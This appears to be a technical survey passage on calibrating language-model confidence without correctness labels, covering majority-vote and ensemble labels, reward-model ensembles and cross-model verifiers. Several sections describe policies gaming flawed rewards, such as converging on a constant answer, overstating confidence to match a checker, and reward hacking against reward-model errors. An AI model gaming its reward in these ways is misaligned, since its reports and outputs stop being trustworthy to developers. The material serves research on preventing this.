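Wilson and colleagues' runs show the start of this process. In the majority-vote run, the average share of rollouts that matched the majority exceeded accuracy by 0.09 at first and by 0.15 later. With true labels, the gap stayed between 0.09 and 0.10. A developer who read the majority's share as the chance that a sampled answer is right would have become increasingly overconfident only in the majority-vote run.

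Training the stated confidence on the votes does no better. In the 0.55 example, a rollout with the wrong answer matches the majority of its group of five 76% of the time, and one with the right answer does so 61% of the time. When the RLCR reward uses the vote as the label, stating these percentages as confidences earns the most reward on average. A policy that states its chance r of matching the majority earns r² on average, so the wrong answer earns 0.58 and the right answer 0.37. The calibration term therefore adds to the wrong answer's advantage, and as the policy converges on that answer, the confidence that earns the most reward for it approaches 100%.

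Exploration keeps agreement below 100%, but the final level depends on the developer's setting and no longer on the language model's knowledge. In Hwang and Hwang's model of a question with ten possible answers, smoothing towards equal probabilities with a weight of 0.05 leaves the leading answer at about 95%, whether it began at 30% or 90%. With a weight above 0.28, all ten answers end at 10%, even if the right one began with a high probability.

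### Labels from a frozen model

The trainer can stop the policy from changing its own labels by computing them once and keeping them fixed. Ni, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning*, with a model that solves mazes by generating a video of the route. Rewarding agreement within each new group of samples can lead the model to agree on useless outputs, such as blank masks when the task is to colour in an object. They therefore sampled ten videos per training maze in advance, used a route as the target only if at least nine videos agreed on it, and rewarded the policy for reproducing that route.

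The original model produced valid routes 59.1% of the time. Fine-tuning and this training raised that to 95.6%, compared with 98.9% when the reward came from true labels. Marking objects in images was harder. Pixels that all ten videos marked belonged to the right object only 64.6% of the time, because the videos often shared the same error.

A fixed target removes the reward for drifting towards a constant answer. It does not preserve uncertainty, because the policy still gets the highest reward by giving the target answer every time. Wilson and colleagues also found a drawback to freezing the target: labels from the untrained model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but pushed the policy much less in the direction of true labels.

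Reinforcement learning from self-feedback (RLSF) uses a different measure of confidence, computed from a frozen model. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025), the frozen model writes ten solutions to each question, each beginning with a different token. Its confidence in a solution is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position in the final answer, averaged over those positions. Solutions with larger average gaps rank higher. These rankings train a reward model, which is then used to train the policy with PPO.

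| Model | MultiArith accuracy | ECE | GSM8K accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.4% | 0.208 | 53.7% | 0.429 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with RLSF | 78.1% | 0.184 | 58.6% | 0.419 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98.1% | 0.074 | 85.6% | 0.122 |
| Gemma 2 2B with RLSF | 98.8% | 0.078 | 88.1% | 0.125 |

Van Niekerk and colleagues write that RLSF improves calibration on all the tasks they examined, but on these two datasets, which contain arithmetic word problems, calibration improved slightly for Qwen and worsened slightly for Gemma. Using the rankings directly in DPO raised Gemma's calibration error further, to 0.105 and 0.174. There is little reason to expect better calibration from these rankings because, like human preference pairs, they don't show how often the model's best solution is wrong.

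### Subtracting agreement across questions

Peer prediction can avoid rewarding constant answers by taking the agreement between answers to the same question and subtracting the agreement between answers to unrelated questions. A policy that always answers "0" has perfect agreement in both comparisons, so its score is 1 − 1 = 0.

In GRPO, the trainer has to subtract a separate penalty from each rollout's reward, based on how often that rollout's answer appears on other questions. Subtracting the same number from every reward in the group would have no effect, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. The penalty also has to take effect early, because once every rollout gives the answer "0", they all receive the same penalty and the policy stops changing.

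A wrong answer passes this check if it is specific to one question. If a policy always gives the same wrong year for a bridge's opening and never gives that year elsewhere, it scores 1 − 0 = 1, the same as it would for the right year.

The score has a further weakness on yes/no questions. Suppose a policy is right in 80% of its rollouts on every question, and "yes" is the right answer to half of the questions. Two rollouts agree 68% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time on different questions, so the policy scores 0.18. If half of the questions have an even number of words, a policy that says "yes" to those and "no" to the rest always agrees with itself on the same question and agrees 50% of the time on different questions, so it scores 0.50. The subtraction rewards answers that depend on the question, even when they depend on something unrelated to the truth.

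Another approach looks for coherence between a model's answers to different questions. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from Anthropic's AI Safety Fellows program, measures how well a separate model can predict the first model's response to one question from its responses to others. To increase this predictability, the first model answers a set of questions, then answers each one again with all the other questions and answers as examples. Repeating this process made the model less prone to adjust its answers to avoid giving offence.

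The benefit hardly extended to other aspects of truth-seeking. None of the study's training signals that were tested outside their own domain and measure made forecasts more accurate. Training directly on the Brier score of forecasts with known outcomes improved both calibration and the separation of likely from unlikely events. Rewarding answers for being predictable from other answers also does little to prevent constant answers, because "0" is easy to predict after a long list of zeros.

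### Paying for agreement only when the answer is right

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, use agreement together with correctness labels. Their method, CSR, compares the meaning of each rollout with that of the others in its group. If c is the correctness label and a the share of the other rollouts that agree, the reward is

c + λ · [c · a + (1 − c)(1 − a)]

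so a right answer earns more when others match it, and a wrong answer earns more when others differ from it. Under majority voting, five identical wrong answers receive full reward. Under CSR they receive nothing. If training works, right answers cluster, wrong ones scatter, and agreement becomes a better sign of correctness. The developer then reads the confidence from several samples, as exp(−H), where H is their semantic entropy.

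Yu and colleagues trained on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, with eight rollouts per question, and tested on HotpotQA and three other sets of factual questions. The averages for a Llama model were as follows.

| Method | Confidence comes from | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | agreement | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| RLVR | agreement | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Rewarding Doubt | stated number | 0.20 | 0.78 |
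| RLCR | stated number | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| CSR | agreement | 0.11 | 0.83 |

The comparison with RLVR is the most direct, because both methods derive confidence from agreement. CSR did better than RLVR on both measures for all three model families. Its advantage over Rewarding Doubt was less consistent, and the two performed almost equally on a Mistral model. CSR also needs several samples for every question a user asks.

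The agreement term could encourage wrong answers on hard questions. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight is right and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The right rollout receives a reward of 1, because no other rollout agrees with it, while each wrong one receives λ. Yu and colleagues raise λ during training until it exceeds the weight of correctness, so the wrong rollouts then receive the larger reward. This may be one reason accuracy on HotpotQA was lower with CSR than with RLVR for all three models, by 3.8 points for Llama and about one point for the other two.

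## Deep ensembles and what their disagreement measures

Sampling one model repeatedly shows how much its answers vary, but not whether an equally good model would have learned something different. A developer can test this by training the same network several times and comparing the results. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the usual method. The developer starts several copies of a network (five by default) from different random parameters and trains each on the whole dataset in its own random order, with a proper scoring rule as the loss. The prediction of this "deep ensemble" is the average of its members' probabilities.

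Training each ensemble member on its own random resample of the data made the results worse, because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Random starting weights and data shuffling made the members different enough. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a single network misclassified 22.2% of the images, an ensemble of five 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten 18.7%.

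Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained ensembles on handwritten digits and then showed them letters, which no member had seen. The averaged predictions became less certain as the ensemble grew, as a developer would want. But the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Because they all made the same mistake, comparing their predictions could not reveal it.

### Two kinds of doubt behind the same average

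An ensemble's average prediction can be uncertain because each member is uncertain or because the members contradict each other. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) separates these using entropy, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the version for ensembles:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

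Researchers call the first part aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome itself, and the disagreement epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. In each row below, the ensemble's average probability of "yes" is 50%.

| Members' probabilities of "yes" | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
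| Half say 90%, half say 10% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Half say 100%, half say 0% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The first row could describe the toss of a fair coin. If every member has trained on thousands of tosses, they all give 50%, and another thousand tosses would not change that. The last row could describe whether a particular bridge opened before 1872, if the training data contain only vague hints about the date. Each member has settled firmly on one answer depending on its random start, and half of them must be wrong. A single reliable record of the opening could correct them, so more data is likely to help only with this second kind of doubt.

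However, a lack of disagreement doesn't show that more data would be useless. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) points out that the members' average entropy includes uncertainty from anything that all of them have failed to learn. Its example is a model that ignores the preceding text and predicts each word according to its overall frequency. The model is perfectly calibrated, and several copies would agree completely, but it has learned almost nothing of what a language model can learn.

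### Estimating the error rate without labels

Disagreement can also be used to estimate how often the members are wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, proved that if the ensemble is calibrated, two separately trained networks disagree, on average, exactly as often as a single network is wrong. The ensemble is calibrated if answers chosen by 80% of its members are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other share.

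Take a group of questions with two possible answers, where 80% of members choose A and 20% choose B. Two members drawn at random disagree if one says A and the other says B, which has a probability of

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

Suppose A is right for 80% of these questions. A random member is wrong 20% of the time when A is right and 80% of the time when B is right, so its error rate is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The two sums match because the correct answer has the same distribution as the answer of another member drawn from the ensemble.

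If A is right only half the time, a random member's error rate is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50. If A is always wrong, the error rate is 0.80. In both cases, the members still disagree at a rate of 0.32.

(These are error rates for an average member. A majority vote would always choose A, so in the calibrated case it would be wrong only 20% of the time.)

Jiang and colleagues found the two rates to be close in practice. They trained pairs of image classifiers on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes.

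| What differed between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters and training data | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting parameters | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training data | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The last two rows are surprising because networks trained on the same images could easily make the same mistakes, and then they would rarely disagree.

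The networks' disagreement rate matches their error rate over the whole test set, but not on each image. Jiang and colleagues cite Nakkiran and Bansal, who found many images on which the networks disagreed more often than they were wrong, and many others on which they disagreed less often. These differences cancelled out, which is good enough for estimating an overall error rate, but a calibration reward needs labels that are right on average within each group of answers the policy can't tell apart.

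### The circularity objection

In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) object that the theorem assumes what it was meant to estimate. They argue that a developer needs labels for new data to check whether an ensemble is calibrated on it. With those labels, the developer could count the errors directly. In the example above, the members' answers don't show whether A is right 80% or 50% of the time.

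Jiang and colleagues accept this in the final version of their paper, but reply that calibration seems safe to assume when the test data resemble the training data. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, even on familiar kinds of images, and it was worse overall on a dataset that mixed in images from another source. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weakest where the networks disagree most. But the actual error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the estimate worked better than the theorem can explain.

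Jiang and colleagues tried larger shifts, training networks on one style of picture (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and testing them on the others. With pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error except when the networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. A developer without labels could not have known which combinations would be exceptions.

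Kirsch and Gal add that this disagreement rate does not measure missing knowledge alone. Two members that give A probabilities of 51% and 49% nearly agree, but they disagree if each has to name a single answer, and the rate counts this the same as a disagreement between two confident members. The theorem also holds for two answers sampled from one calibrated network, so it doesn't depend on separate training.

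### Language-model ensembles that share a base

Pretraining five large language models for an ensemble would take about five times as much compute as pretraining one. Keeping all five in memory is "impossible in many settings", according to Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*. They instead keep one pretrained model fixed and train several small sets of additional parameters, called low-rank adapters (LoRA), from different random starts. Each adapter combined with the base model is one member of the ensemble. Wang and colleagues report consistent gains in accuracy and in the quality of the uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) used the same approach with Mistral-7B to measure how the model's uncertainty on three sets of multiple-choice questions changed during fine-tuning.

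A cheaper ensemble is also a less varied one. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the loss of variety using small models that predict text one character at a time. They trained a model part of the way, made copies, and continued training each copy with the remaining data in a different order. They then compared the copies' disagreement with that of models trained separately from the start. The measure of disagreement was the average distance between the members' predictions and their pooled prediction. The results fit a simple curve:

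share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857 × (share of training in common)^0.445

| Training in common | Disagreement lost |
|---|---|
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 82% |

They branched at four points between 0.5% and 62.5% of training, so the last row is an extrapolation. Early training matters most, since sharing only the first tenth removes almost a third of the disagreement. Uncertainty methods that compare checkpoints from the end of a single run should therefore find relatively little disagreement.

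Pairs of adapters trained on a model 62.5% of the way through training disagreed only a quarter to half as much as full copies that branched at the same point. Combined with the curve, this leaves roughly 8% to 15% of the original disagreement. Larger adapters disagreed more, but even very large ones disagreed less than half as much as full copies. Adapters on a finished commercial model share all of its pretraining, so they may differ even less.

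Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained ensemble members with a penalty for making similar predictions. The penalty increased disagreement, but it also made each member worse, which cancelled most of the benefit for the ensemble.

The same study's results are more encouraging for models trained separately from the start. Making these models ten times larger still leaves 63% to 83% of their disagreement, depending on the model family. The errors that all members share seem to shrink faster. In one family, trained on the web-text collection C4, the fitted curves imply that the same increase in size leaves 69% of the disagreement but only 58% of the shared error. Disagreement would then cover a growing part of what larger models don't know. How fast that part grows is uncertain because the estimate of the shared error depends on how unpredictable text itself is, which nobody knows exactly.

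### Disagreement and factual error

All of these figures concern the next token, and two models can disagree about it because they would word a sentence differently. After "The bridge", one might expect "opened" and the other "was", although both would then give the same year. For the larger public models in the study, disagreement identified the contexts with high estimated error better than a single model's entropy did. The researchers estimated the error by comparing each model with a stronger one, such as Qwen2.5-72B, so any mistake that the stronger model also made did not count.

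Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how well disagreement among adapters predicts factual errors in free text. The closest evidence is older and concerns human preferences. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built ensembles of reward models for judging summaries. Every member started from the same pretrained language model, with 417 million parameters in most experiments. Each had a randomly initialized final layer and its own random half of the comparisons, and training updated the whole network.

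To measure error exactly, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. They drew labels from it to train the ensemble, then checked whether the members disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was at most 0.36. It rose modestly with more members and larger models. The ensemble's average probabilities of human preference were well calibrated in the main experiments, so they were a better guide than the disagreement.

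Disagreement also failed as a way to choose training data. Gleave and Irving used it to choose which 4,096 comparisons to reveal to the model, on the theory that labels are most useful where the members disagree. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen comparisons. The researchers suspected that members fine-tuned from one base model were too similar, and suggested that several smaller, separately pretrained models might work better.

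### Subtracting the spread from the reward

Ensembles are the main way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). Researchers usually use them to stop a policy from exploiting a reward model's mistakes. If several reward models make different mistakes, their scores will vary widely on a response that one of them overrates, and the trainer can reduce the reward accordingly.

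Suppose three reward models all give response A a score of 4, but give response B scores of 2, 5 and 8.

| Way of combining the scores | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 5 |
| Lowest score | 4 | 2 |
| Mean minus a quarter of the variance | 4 | 3.5 |

The mean favours B, and the two cautious rules favour A. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. The cautious reward is

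−β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average over the members' scores r, and a smaller β means more caution. As β grows, the formula approaches the mean, and as β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. With β = 2, response B gets 3.7, close to the 3.5 in the table.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used a separate "gold" reward model in place of human raters to detect when higher scores no longer meant better responses. In one test, the system chose the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. Both cautious rules kept the gold score from falling as the number of responses grew, but taking the mean did not when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for drifting from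 the original model.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) shows that reward models that differed from pretraining onwards formed better ensembles than those that differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds of ensemble did better than a single reward model, but neither eliminated reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward. In some cases all members overrated the same flawed responses, so subtracting the spread of their scores barely lowered the reward.

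Later work has mostly tried to make ensembles use fewer computing resources. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attached three output layers, or heads, to one reward model with 1.3 billion parameters. In PPO training, this worked about as well as three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which adapters protected against reward hacking better than heads did. But *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found that ordinary adapters were too similar to give useful uncertainty estimates, and added a training term to make them differ more.

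Heads can also disagree for reasons unrelated to missing data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten heads on a single Gemma-2B-IT model, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total. This takes 9.34 gigabytes of storage, compared with about 90 for ten separate models. But fitting a single linear layer to preference pairs is a problem with no separate local optima, so heads trained to completion on the same pairs should end up with nearly the same scores. Any remaining disagreement would mostly reflect where each head started and when its training stopped.

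The spread of scores can also overstate how much the ensemble members disagree. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports that when ten reward heads on a shared Llama-3.2-1B base scored the same response, the median variance of their scores was above 3.81 in every dataset, or a standard deviation of about 2. But preference training determines only differences between scores, so one head may score everything 2 points higher than another without preferring different responses. The paper therefore also compares score differences between accepted and rejected responses, which removes such shifts. These differences can still vary across heads that all prefer the same response, because one head may use a wider range of scores than another.

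Evidence from 2026 does not settle how well the penalties work for current language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when ensemble members disagree or when human ratings vary, and reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking among agents in simple grid worlds. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that cautious training can make later reward hacking worse in reasoning models. It used three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models to supply the reward and measure uncertainty, but the caution came from keeping the policy close to its starting point during earlier preference training. It therefore studied a related method and did not test subtracting the ensemble's spread from the reward.

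### Doubt about preference and doubt about truth

Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, even a varied one, measures uncertainty about what people prefer rather than about what is correct. If raters consistently favour flattering answers, every member can learn this preference and give a false but flattering answer a high score, so the average is high and the spread is small. Members may disagree sharply about two accurate answers that differ only in tone if the raters had no consistent preference about tone. A penalty on the spread would then discourage an accurate answer and barely affect the false one.

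The penalty also does not train the policy to state its confidence accurately. If the reward models in an ensemble had the bias that Leng and colleagues found, their scores would mostly agree in ranking "Confidence: 9" above "Confidence: 3", whether or not the answer is right.

To use an ensemble in a calibration term, as Sahoo suggested, the trainer has to convert the ensemble's answers into a label for each rollout. For example, the trainer can pick a random member of a language-model ensemble and mark the rollout correct if that member gives the same answer. As with any stand-in label, the policy then learns to output the probability of a match as its confidence. If 80% of members answer A, the policy learns to give A 80% confidence, which is calibrated if answers with that level of agreement are right 80% of the time.

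If A is right only half the time, the stated confidence is 30 percentage points too high. Training also pushes the policy towards A, because A earns an average RLCR reward of 0.64 while B earns 0.04. With true labels, both would earn 0.25. Keeping the ensemble members fixed prevents the labels from drifting during training, but the policy still learns the mistakes the members share.

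## Different models as checks on one another

Copies of one network share most of what they learned, including mistakes. A developer could instead check the policy against a model that another company built from different data. Self-consistent errors often differ between models, so a second model may well reject a wrong date that the first repeats in every sample. The value of this check depends on how often both models are wrong and how often they then give the same wrong answer.

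### What agreement is worth

Suppose two models are each wrong on 30% of questions, and both are wrong on 20%. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, or on 12% of all questions. Both are right on 100 − 30 − 30 + 20 = 60% of questions. They therefore agree on 60 + 12 = 72% of questions, and when they agree they are right 0.60/0.72 = 83% of the time.

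The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Both right | Same wrong answer | Different answers | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 60% | 12% | 28% | 83% |
| Mistakes are independent, so both are wrong on 9% | 49% | 5% | 46% | 90% |
| Wrong answers never coincide | 60% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Yes/no questions, so wrong answers always coincide | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |

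In the first row, each model is right only 36% of the time when the two disagree (10/28). A developer who knew these figures could replace a confidence of 70% in every answer with 83% when the models agree and 36% when they disagree. But calculating these figures requires knowing how often the models share errors, which takes correctness labels and can't be worked out from the disagreement rate alone. The disagreement rate in the first row is 28%, close to the 30% error rate, as the disagreement theorem would predict for a calibrated ensemble. In the last row it is 20%, with the same error rate.

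### How often models make the same mistake

The 60% in this example is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on a HuggingFace leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm, where random choice would give 33%. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, where random choice would give 13%.

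Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models. Accuracy mattered more on the Helm leaderboard, where raising either model's accuracy by one standard deviation increased the agreement rate by about 5 percentage points, and coming from the same company increased it by about 2. On HuggingFace, coming from the same company added about 7 points and accuracy only about 1.

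Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link between accuracy and shared mistakes, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52 of them by chance if their answers were independent. If they actually agree on 72%, κ is about 0.42. The full version of κ uses the probabilities the models give to each option. Among 130 models, κ between models from different developers rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise.

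The pattern continues in recent models. In September 2026, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each matched the reference verdict on 91% to 93% of pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. (In the worked example above it is 0.52.) The usual way to express this loss is the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth:

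n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation. With ρ = 0.56, three judges are worth 1.4 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.56, or about 1.8. This number describes how much averaging reduces random error and doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be.

Studies disagree about whether it helps to choose a model from another family, but it seems to help a little at best. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images and found a correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a smaller gap, 0.53 against 0.46, on a mixture of easier tests. Hossain and colleagues found almost no gap among frontier judges. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which used rough numerical estimates, models of the same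 family were not measurably more alike than models of different families, and 30 answers from different models were worth only 1.65 independent ones.

Different models make some of the same errors because some questions are hard for all of them. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that mixing models removes the extra errors that copies of one model share, but not those due to difficulty. Models that fail also often choose the same wrong option, which difficulty alone would not explain. On questions about Colombian law, models that failed did so 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of these questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

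Mistakes in the answer key also add to the measured overlap between models' errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found a question on which all 37 models tested chose the same "wrong" option, and traced some such cases to flawed questions. In forecasting, unlikely outcomes may also add to the overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. If the error is the forecast minus the outcome, even perfect forecasters would have correlated errors, because an unlikely outcome would make all their forecasts miss in the same direction.

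Nearly all of these tests were multiple choice. Wrong answers can differ in more ways when models answer in free text, so agreement should be more informative, but a model is also less likely to guess right. Chen gave a large pool of models difficult science questions without the options, and on 12.7% of them, every model was wrong. Comparing the models' answers to such questions can at best reveal that something is wrong.

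### Scoring an answer by its probability under a second model

A second model doesn't have to write its own answer to serve as a check. In March 2026, Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, proposed cross-model perplexity. One model, the generator, answers a question. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the answer in a single pass and assigns a probability to each token of the answer. The score is

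exp(−(1/T) · Σ log pᵥ(token))

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and pᵥ the verifier's probability for each token, given everything before it. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.8 scores 1.25, and one with a probability of 0.02 scores 50. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5-7B assigns that token a low probability, so the score is high.

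Cross-model entropy uses the same pass to measure how widely the verifier spreads its probability at each position in the answer, regardless of which token the generator chose there. If the verifier spreads its probability across many possible years, the entropy is high whatever year the generator wrote.

Gorbett and Jana tested pairs of models with at most 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, cross-model perplexity distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own entropy. The table covers more methods, but only for pairs in which the verifier was over five points more accurate than the generator.

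| Average AUROC | MMLU | TriviaQA with source text | TriviaQA from memory | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Verifier gives the same answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

On MMLU, where a generator can be wrong with little sign of doubt, cross-model perplexity was clearly better than the generator's own entropy. OLMo-7B's entropy had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, while the perplexity of its answers under Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.90. On TriviaQA, the generator's own entropy did better.

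Checking whether the verifier gave the same answer as the generator beat both cross-model scores on every dataset. The lead was largest on GSM8K's word problems, probably because two models rarely give the same wrong number and several verifiers were far more accurate than their generators. Gorbett and Jana argue for perplexity because it takes little compute, since the verifier doesn't have to generate anything. Much of this advantage would disappear in GRPO training. The verifier could answer each question once, and the trainer could compare that answer with all 32 rollouts, whereas perplexity needs a separate pass for each rollout.

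The scores also depend on how accurate the verifier is. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B were almost equally accurate on TriviaQA with source text. When Qwen checked Mistral's answers there, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.85. Gorbett and Jana did not test a verifier less accurate than its generator. Perplexity can also penalize a true answer for its wording, which matters little when the answer is a letter or a year but would matter a lot for a biography.

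### Learning which models to trust

With more than two models, the pattern of agreement can show which of them deserve more weight. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, adapt a method that statisticians introduced in 1979 for estimating observers' error rates. It assumes that every question has one true answer, which each model gives with a fixed probability called its reliability. Expectation maximization then estimates the reliabilities without any labels:

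1. Give every model the same starting reliability, here 0.6.
2. For each question, use the reliabilities to calculate how likely each candidate answer is to be the true one.
3. Set each model's reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the reliabilities stop changing.

On a question with four candidate answers, model 1 might give A while models 2 and 3 give B. In the first round, with every reliability at 0.6, B has a probability of 76% and A has 17%, so this question lowers model 1's estimated reliability. But if model 1 agrees with the others on most questions, while models 2 and 3 often give answers that no other model gives, model 1 might have a reliability of 0.8 after several rounds and the other two 0.5. The single vote for A then outweighs the two for B, with a probability of 52% for A and 39% for B.

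Rozza and colleagues ran nine models, each with at most 3 billion parameters, on 1,560 questions, most of them multiple-choice. They sampled eight answers from each model to each question, so that a model could split its vote. They estimated the reliabilities on half of the questions and measured accuracy on the other half.

| Method | Uses correctness labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, one answer per model | no | 63.0% |
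| Equal weights, split votes | no | 71.4% |
| Best single model | yes, to choose it | 75.0% |
| Weights from measured accuracy, split votes | yes | 76.2% |
| Jury, split votes | no | 76.9% |

The jury did about as well as the same voting rule with weights based on correctness labels. Most of its lead over the best single model came from 120 mathematics problems, where that model was weak and others were stronger.

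The method assumes that once the true answer is fixed, the models' mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other candidates. Rozza and colleagues checked this assumption against the answer key and found it false. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than independence predicts, by 10.3 percentage points if they came from the same family and 11.6 points if they didn't. Adding a shared wrong answer that could attract several models slightly lowered the jury's accuracy.

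The false assumption may do little harm to the choice of answer, which needs only sensible weights, but it does more harm to the probabilities. The jury's confidence averaged 99.1%, although only 76.9% of its answers were right. This is partly because it counts a model's eight samples as eight separate pieces of evidence. When Rozza and colleagues counted them as one, confidence still averaged 91.7%.

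The starting value of 0.6, which assumes that the models are usually right, matters too. When the method used only one answer per model, starting at 0.3 led to a solution that gave the strongest models very low reliabilities and was right about 9% of the time. That solution fitted the pattern of answers better than the useful one did, so the method avoided it only by starting at 0.6.

### Putting a second model into the reward

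In the RLCR reward, a second model can replace the ensemble member as the checker whose answer a rollout has to match. The policy still earns the most reward by stating the probability of a match. In the worked example, 86% of right answers (60 of every 70) and 40% of wrong ones (12 of every 30) match the checker's. If these rates held for every kind of answer, the policy would state 86% for answers that are certain to be right and 40% for answers that are certain to be wrong. Its average confidence would be 72%, close to its accuracy of 70%, so a developer who compared only the averages would miss the miscalibration. If both models shared a misconception, the policy would learn to state 100% confidence in it.

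The policy can influence a checker with fixed parameters less easily than its own votes. Answering "0" to everything no longer works, because the checker's answers don't change to match. But the policy can still change its own answers, and it gets the highest reward by always giving the checker's answer with full confidence. With a checker that is right 70% of the time, such a policy would also be right 70% of the time but would state 100% confidence. If the policy was more accurate than the checker before training, training would make it less accurate.

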